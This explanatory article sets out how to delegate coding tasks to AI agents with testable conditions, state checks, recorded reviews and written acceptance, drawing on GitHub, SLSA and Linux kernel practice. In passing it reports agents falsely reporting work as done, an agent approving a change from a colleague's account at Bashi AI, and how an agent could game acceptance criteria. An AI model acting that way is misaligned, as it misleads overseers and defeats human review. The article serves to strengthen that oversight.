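AI reviewers took over much of the review work at He's company, and reverts didn't rise. AI reviewers may be able to replace people, or the agents' code may have improved and the AI reviews added little. There is little direct evidence of their value. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Sun and others in which comments by AI tools on human-written code led to changes less often than comments by people. Developers may have ignored some good advice, but that advice couldn't protect the code unless they acted on it.

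An AI can be good at predicting what people will accept. Qi and colleagues showed a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of performance fixes without the outcomes. Both fixes in a pair came from the same project and the same agent, but one had been merged and the other rejected. When choosing which fix it would merge, the model picked the merged one in 33 pairs. It may have seen some of these public merge requests in training, and the merged versions may have been tidier because reviewers had already asked for changes. Even without those doubts, agreeing with maintainers would be a modest achievement, because nine of 30 merged fixes brought no real gain.

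In the same study, an AI reviewer was more useful for testing the 23 rejected fixes. For each fix, the researchers gave a Claude Opus agent the project, the two versions of the code and the claimed improvement, but didn't tell it that the fix had been rejected. The agent built what it could, ran both versions and compared them. In 13 cases it found no improvement or a worse result. One fix to Cal.com's scheduling software made it 25% slower and caused it to return only half the available time slots for one time zone. In another project, the code didn't contain the described change.

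The agent had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes, so some claims may have failed because it measured the wrong thing. Still, another person can repeat a measurement. An AI that runs the software also has better evidence than the AI judges described earlier, which only read transcripts or web pages.

When an AI reviews work before a person does, the share of faults they catch together depends on how carefully the person still checks. Suppose a colleague working alone would catch 50% of faults, and an AI reviewer that catches 60% goes first. If the colleague still catches half of what is left, together they catch 80%. If the AI's approval reassures him and he catches only a quarter of what is left, the total drops to 70%, which is still better than he would do alone. But if the AI catches only 30% and he relaxes so much that he catches only 20% of the rest, the total is 44%, which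 is worse than he would do alone.

These percentages are invented, and these studies didn't measure how much an AI's approval makes the next person less careful. Research on automation bias suggests that it does so somewhat, and that telling people to stay alert won't help much. The content of the AI's review may make a difference. If the review is just "The validation logic looks correct", the colleague has a reason to stop reading. If it reports that the old form rejected "SW1A 1AA" and the new one accepted it, he can check by typing in the postcode himself.

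## Setting up delegation so that finished, checked and accepted stay separate

The employee can arrange for evidence like that before the work starts. Her next job for the agent is the one she forgot to write down last time. The shop should store every British postcode in one format, in capitals with a single space, so that the courier's software can read it. The agent has to change the order form and convert 8,000 addresses already in the database. She can organize the job in five steps:

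1. Write conditions of completion that somebody can test.
2. Name the person who will check the work, and list the evidence the agent has to return.
3. When the agent reports back, run the state check before anyone reads the report.
4. Have the reviewer record which version they examined, what they looked at and what they left out.
5. Accept the result in writing, or reopen the task.

### Before the agent starts

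"Tidy up the postcodes" gives nobody a way to show that the work is unfinished. GitHub advises people who assign issues to Copilot to describe what "done" looks like, and suggests issue templates with a field for acceptance criteria. The field helps only if its contents are testable, meaning that two people could check the finished work separately and get the same answer. For this job she writes:

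- The form accepts "SW1A 1AA", "SW1A1AA" and "sw1a 1aa", and stores each of them as "SW1A 1AA".
- If the agent can't tell what a postcode should be, it leaves the address alone and puts it on a list of at most 50 exceptions.
- A search of the database finds no other British postcode in the wrong format.
- The database holds as many addresses as before, and the Irish ones haven't changed.

Without the limit of 50, the agent could meet the conditions by listing every address as an exception. The last condition protects what the agent should leave alone. She also keeps a few test postcodes to herself, so a form that handles only the listed examples will fail her tests.

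Next she names one reviewer, a developer who knows how the courier's software reads addresses and could notice problems that her conditions don't cover. She also names a deputy, who takes over if the first person doesn't take on the review within a day.

Someone delegating work to an agent could borrow the rules on evidence used for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires an AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug to try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault on demand, unless the bug is trivial. The assistant must then build the fix and verify it with the reproducer or a complete new analysis. If it couldn't build or test the fix, or couldn't produce a reproducer, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers were losing too much time to unverified reports and untested fixes.

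The employee asks for the version's identifier, the searches the agent ran and their output, the number of addresses before and after, the exceptions, and any condition the agent didn't test. Agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable, so she asks mostly for things that someone else can run again.

### How often agents' requests carry matching evidence

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure how often pull requests already contain evidence that fits the change. They compared 1,454 agent-written pull requests with 1,454 human-written ones from the same 741 projects, opened within 90 days of each other and similar in size where possible.

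Their program uses the V-model, an engineering scheme that pairs each kind of design work with a kind of test. For example, a new rule for formatting postcodes calls for a test of that rule, while a change to how the form passes addresses to the courier calls for a test of the two systems together. For each pair, the table gives the share of applicable requests that had matching evidence.

| Work and matching evidence | Agents' requests | People's requests |
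|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement, with evidence that the change meets it | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| Changed behavior of the whole system, with an end-to-end test | 33.0% | 15.0% |
| A changed connection between parts, with an integration test | 28.0% | 11.7% |
| Changed logic in one part, with a unit test | 57.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers had predicted that agents would leave a change without a matching check more often than people would, but the program's results suggested the opposite. Those results don't show that agents verify their work better. A fixed rule decided the unit-test row from the project's files, while an AI model that also read the request's description judged the other three. The gap between agents and people is 16 to 18 percentage points in the rows the model judged, but only 6 in the unit-test row.

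Agents' requests more often linked to an issue (29.7% against 11.6%) and included tests (32.5% against 23.7%). After the researchers adjusted for both differences and for size, the gap in unit tests disappeared and the other gaps fell to between 7 and 11 points. Dautovi and Wu conclude that a measure of this kind partly reflects how a request is presented, not only the checking behind it.

The program also fell short of the researchers' accuracy requirement, which was at least 80% agreement with human labels for each kind of evidence. On a reference set of 25 requests, agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. When they ran it again on the same requests, about a quarter of its verdicts changed. The unit-test rule gave stable answers, but it accepts any existing test file with a similar name, even if the test doesn't exercise the changed code. The percentages it produced are therefore unreliable, and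 a project may also keep evidence somewhere other than the pull request.

The two people who labelled the reference set agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It may be hard to decide afterwards whether evidence fits a change when nobody has stated what evidence would be enough. That is a reason to write the conditions first, although the study didn't test whether doing so helps.

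### When the work comes back

The agent reports that it has converted all 8,000 addresses. Before anyone reads further, the employee's script applies the change to a copy of the database, runs the searches and submits her test postcodes to the form. She or a colleague writes the script, not the agent.

Suppose the search finds 37 lower-case postcodes that aren't on the list of exceptions. She sends the task back with three of them as examples, before a reviewer has spent any time on it. If she had read a confident report first, she might have explained the 37 away.

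If the state check passes, the reviewer reads the code and the report. He focuses on what the conditions don't cover, such as whether the developers could reverse the conversion if the courier rejected the new format. The employee saves the script's output with the version's identifier.

### Recording the review

GitHub's approval button records an account, a time and a version. The reviewer can add the rest in a comment:

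| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | The named developer, in person. An AI tool drafted two comments on style |
| Version | 4f2a9c1 |
| Examined | Read the form's code and the conversion script, reran the searches, opened 20 converted addresses |
| Not examined | The separate database of telephone orders |
| Result | May go ahead, with a backup first |

The "not examined" line shows the employee where there could still be faults. If the telephone orders matter, she can have someone check them before the merge. Without that line, she would have to guess what the reviewer had examined. The backup is a condition, so somebody has to confirm it before the merge.

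Linux kernel developers have long separated these statements. They email changes, called patches, and add lines called tags. Each tag commits the person it names to something different. The table is based on *Submitting patches* in the kernel documentation.

| Tag | What the person commits to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | They wrote the patch or have the right to pass it on under its license | Whether the patch works |
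| Acked-by | They have at least reviewed the patch and accept it | Whether they mean all of it or only the part that affects their own code |
| Tested-by | They tested it successfully in some environment | Whether it works in others |
| Reviewed-by | They did a technical review, are satisfied with the answers to their concerns, and know of no problem that should keep the patch out | Whether it will do its job, since the statement excludes any warranty |
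| Cc | Nothing. They had a chance to comment and didn't | Whether they read it |

In kernel development, an "ack" (short for "acknowledge") commits a developer to much more than acknowledging an alert does. It is still less formal than a sign-off, and whoever merges a patch sometimes turns a casual "looks good to me" into an Acked-by line. The Cc tag is unusual because it records that someone had the chance to comment on a patch and didn't.

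When a patch changes substantially, its author should remove the Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags and usually mention the removal. This rule relies on the author to judge what counts as substantial, even though the author is the person who would most like to keep the tags.

AI agents may not add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify where the code came from. The person who submits the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. If an assistant finds a bug, a person must send the report. These rules make somebody answerable for each patch, but they can't ensure that this person read it.

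### Rules that give an approval force

A Reviewed-by tag is an opinion, and a maintainer can merge a patch without one. On GitHub, a project's administrators can block any merge that lacks a set number of approvals. They can also have GitHub cancel existing approvals whenever the code changes, so the team does not have to decide whether a change is substantial. Both rules cover only the branches the administrators choose, which is why outdated approvals still counted on Bashi AI's other branches.

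GitHub and Microsoft differ on who may not approve Copilot's work. GitHub's introduction to the agent excludes the person who created the issue from being the final approver. Microsoft's training unit excludes the developer who gave Copilot the task. In the postcode task, the employee did both, so either rule excludes her. If a colleague had written the issue and she had assigned it, GitHub's wording would exclude him and Microsoft's would exclude her. The safest reviewer is therefore someone who neither wrote the issue nor assigned it.

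If someone other than the delegator reviews the work, the record keeps that review separate from her decision to accept the result. There is a case for letting her do the review, since nobody knows better what she wanted, but she would repeat any mistake she made in the request.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security requirements that helps people judge how far to trust the way someone produced a piece of software. Its source track covers how the code itself is handled and has four levels. According to SLSA's *Source*, the highest level requires two trusted persons, meaning humans the organization has authorized, to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. The two can be the submitter and one reviewer, or two reviewers.

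An agent isn't a person, so a request from an agent's own account needs two human reviewers. The text doesn't rule out the delegator as one of them. The two-party rule has three further parts that matter here:

- **Final version.** If anyone changes the code during the review, reviewers have to look at those changes too.
- **One context.** An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, apart from well-understood automatic merges.
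- **Trusted robots.** An organization can exempt a program from review, for example one that updates outside components. Nobody may be able to alter the program's identity or code alone. A coding agent that follows one employee's typed instructions seems a poor fit, though each organization decides for itself.

The platform that hosts the code issues attestations, which are signed records of how each version came about. Software can check the cryptographic signature to confirm that the platform issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record can show when a version entered the branch, which accounts took part and which rules the platform enforced. SLSA also requires the platform to track whether a rule applied without interruption. If a company suspends its approval rule for a week, the period of continuous enforcement starts again, so a later reader can see the lapse.

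A signature can't prove that a person was using the account. If an agent submits an approval from a colleague's account, as happened at Bashi AI, the platform would record two parties because two accounts were used. The record also doesn't show whether anyone read the code closely. SLSA only recommends that reviews cover security, and it doesn't require anyone to test whether the change works as intended. Two people could honestly approve the postcode conversion under these rules without looking at any converted addresses.

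### Accepting the result or reopening the task

The employee now compares the result with what she wanted. It may meet every condition and still not be right, for instance because the courier's software also needs the county. She then adds the missing condition and reopens the task. If the agent's software can't reopen finished tasks, she starts a new one that refers to the old.

If she is satisfied, she records her name, the date, the version and any gap she accepts: "Accepted 4f2a9c1. Telephone orders not converted. Check with the courier on Thursday." She includes a follow-up date because some faults appear only in use.

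A merge can make it look as if the employee has already accepted the work. According to the Linux kernel documentation, some bug trackers automatically close a report once developers apply the patch that refers to it. A team that treats closed issues as accepted work would then be counting merges as acceptances. The employee can avoid this by leaving the issue open until she has written her acceptance, or by using a separate label for accepted work.

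### What the checks cost

Suppose a team delegates 40 tasks a week, and agents wrongly report four of them as done. A state check takes five minutes per task and catches 80% of the false reports. A human review takes 20 minutes per task and catches 60%. These numbers are invented, and the example doesn't count good work that a check wrongly rejects.

| Policy | Time per week | False reports left |
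|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | 4 |
| Human review of everything | 13 h 20 min | 1.6 |
| State check of everything | 3 h 20 min | 0.8 |
| State check, then review of what passes | 15 h 36 min | 0.32 |
| State check, then review of the eight riskiest | 6 h | 0.56 |

Running the state check first saves about an hour of review, because on average 3.2 tasks go back before a reviewer opens them.

The figure of 0.32 (4 × 0.2 × 0.4) assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch a false report the script missed as any other. The number of false reports left ranges from zero, if he catches all those the script missed, to 0.8, if he catches none of them and the 12 hours of review add nothing.

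The actual figure is probably higher than 0.32. The script and the reviewer may both rely on the same mistaken condition. If the employee wrote that Jersey postcodes don't count as British, the script would skip them, and so would a reviewer working from her list. Some faults are hard for anybody to find, such as one that appears only when two customers order at the same moment. A passing check may also reassure the reviewer, which is how automation bias works. If he catches only 30% of what the script missed, 0.56 are left. He can reduce the overlap between what he and the script miss by starting from the original request and trying his own inputs.

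Reviewing only the high-risk tasks saves most of the review time. Suppose eight of the tasks that pass the state check each week affect payments or customers' data, and half of the remaining false reports come from those eight. Reviewing them takes 2 hours 40 minutes and catches 0.24 false reports a week, or about one a month. Reviewing the other 29 or so takes over nine and a half hours and catches the same number.

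Faults in the risky group also do more damage than faults in the other tasks. If a fault in the risky group takes 30 hours to fix, reviewing those eight tasks saves about seven hours of repairs a week. If a fault in one of the other tasks takes an hour to fix, reviewing all of those saves about a quarter of an hour.

This works only if the team can tell which tasks are risky. A change to the wording of a receipt may look harmless and still break the tax calculation. Reviewing two of the other tasks at random each week would take 40 minutes and help reveal such mistakes, but it wouldn't quickly show that the rest are sound. Even if all 26 tasks reviewed over 13 weeks were sound, up to about 11% of the rest could still be faulty.

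### Which records are worth keeping

One objection to this procedure is that more fields and signatures lead to box-ticking. A busy reviewer might paste the same comment under every request, which makes the record look better even as the checking gets worse. The emergency department that required every doctor to click an acknowledgement reached 100% acknowledgement, but nobody knows whether this improved patient care.

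Linux kernel developers tried requiring a field to disclose AI use, but it failed. In early 2026 they began requiring patches made with AI help to carry an Assisted-by tag naming the tool and the model. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relays a count from the news site LWN, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%, carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using such tools. Some contributors had never read the rule, others feared a backlash, and few maintainers were asking about AI use.

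In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed cutting the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", because the model's name gave software companies free advertising and developers little information. Jeff Layton, a developer at Red Hat, added his Reviewed-by line to that patch. The same month he proposed dropping the requirement altogether, since the data was unreliable and nobody had explained what it was for. His two positions are compatible, because a reviewer can add a Reviewed-by line and still think the patch could be better.

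Others defended the tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied in the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. According to Linux Stans, the developer Laurent Pinchart argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. But on 8 October about 30 leading developers agreed to drop the tag, and the kernel's page on AI assistants no longer mentions it.

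The requirement failed because contributors could leave the tag out without anyone noticing, and few maintainers did anything differently when it was there. A field is worth its cost if somebody makes a decision with it and a false entry has some chance of coming to light. These pass that test:

| Field | Who fills it in | What somebody does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software | Cancels checks and approvals when the work changes |
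| Conditions and test results | The delegator writes the conditions, and a script adds the results | Sends failed work back before a person reads it |
| Reviewer, and any agent that acted for them | The reviewer | Decides whether another person should look |
| What the reviewer didn't examine | The reviewer | Chooses what to check next |
| Acceptance | The delegator | Closes the task or reopens it |

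A box marked "I reviewed this carefully" fails the test because everyone would tick it. A note that someone has opened the completion report also fails. The agent's name and model are worth keeping if the software can fill them in and the team compares agents' success rates. Otherwise they could end up like Assisted-by.

For a small job, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the order form, it is enough to record the version, a passing check and the delegator's acceptance. A full review record would take longer to write than the correction itself. On larger jobs, "not examined" is the field reviewers are most likely to complete out of habit, because admitting a gap can lead to more work. If 20 reviews in a row list nothing there, the team could pick one and ask the reviewer how he checked the telephone orders.
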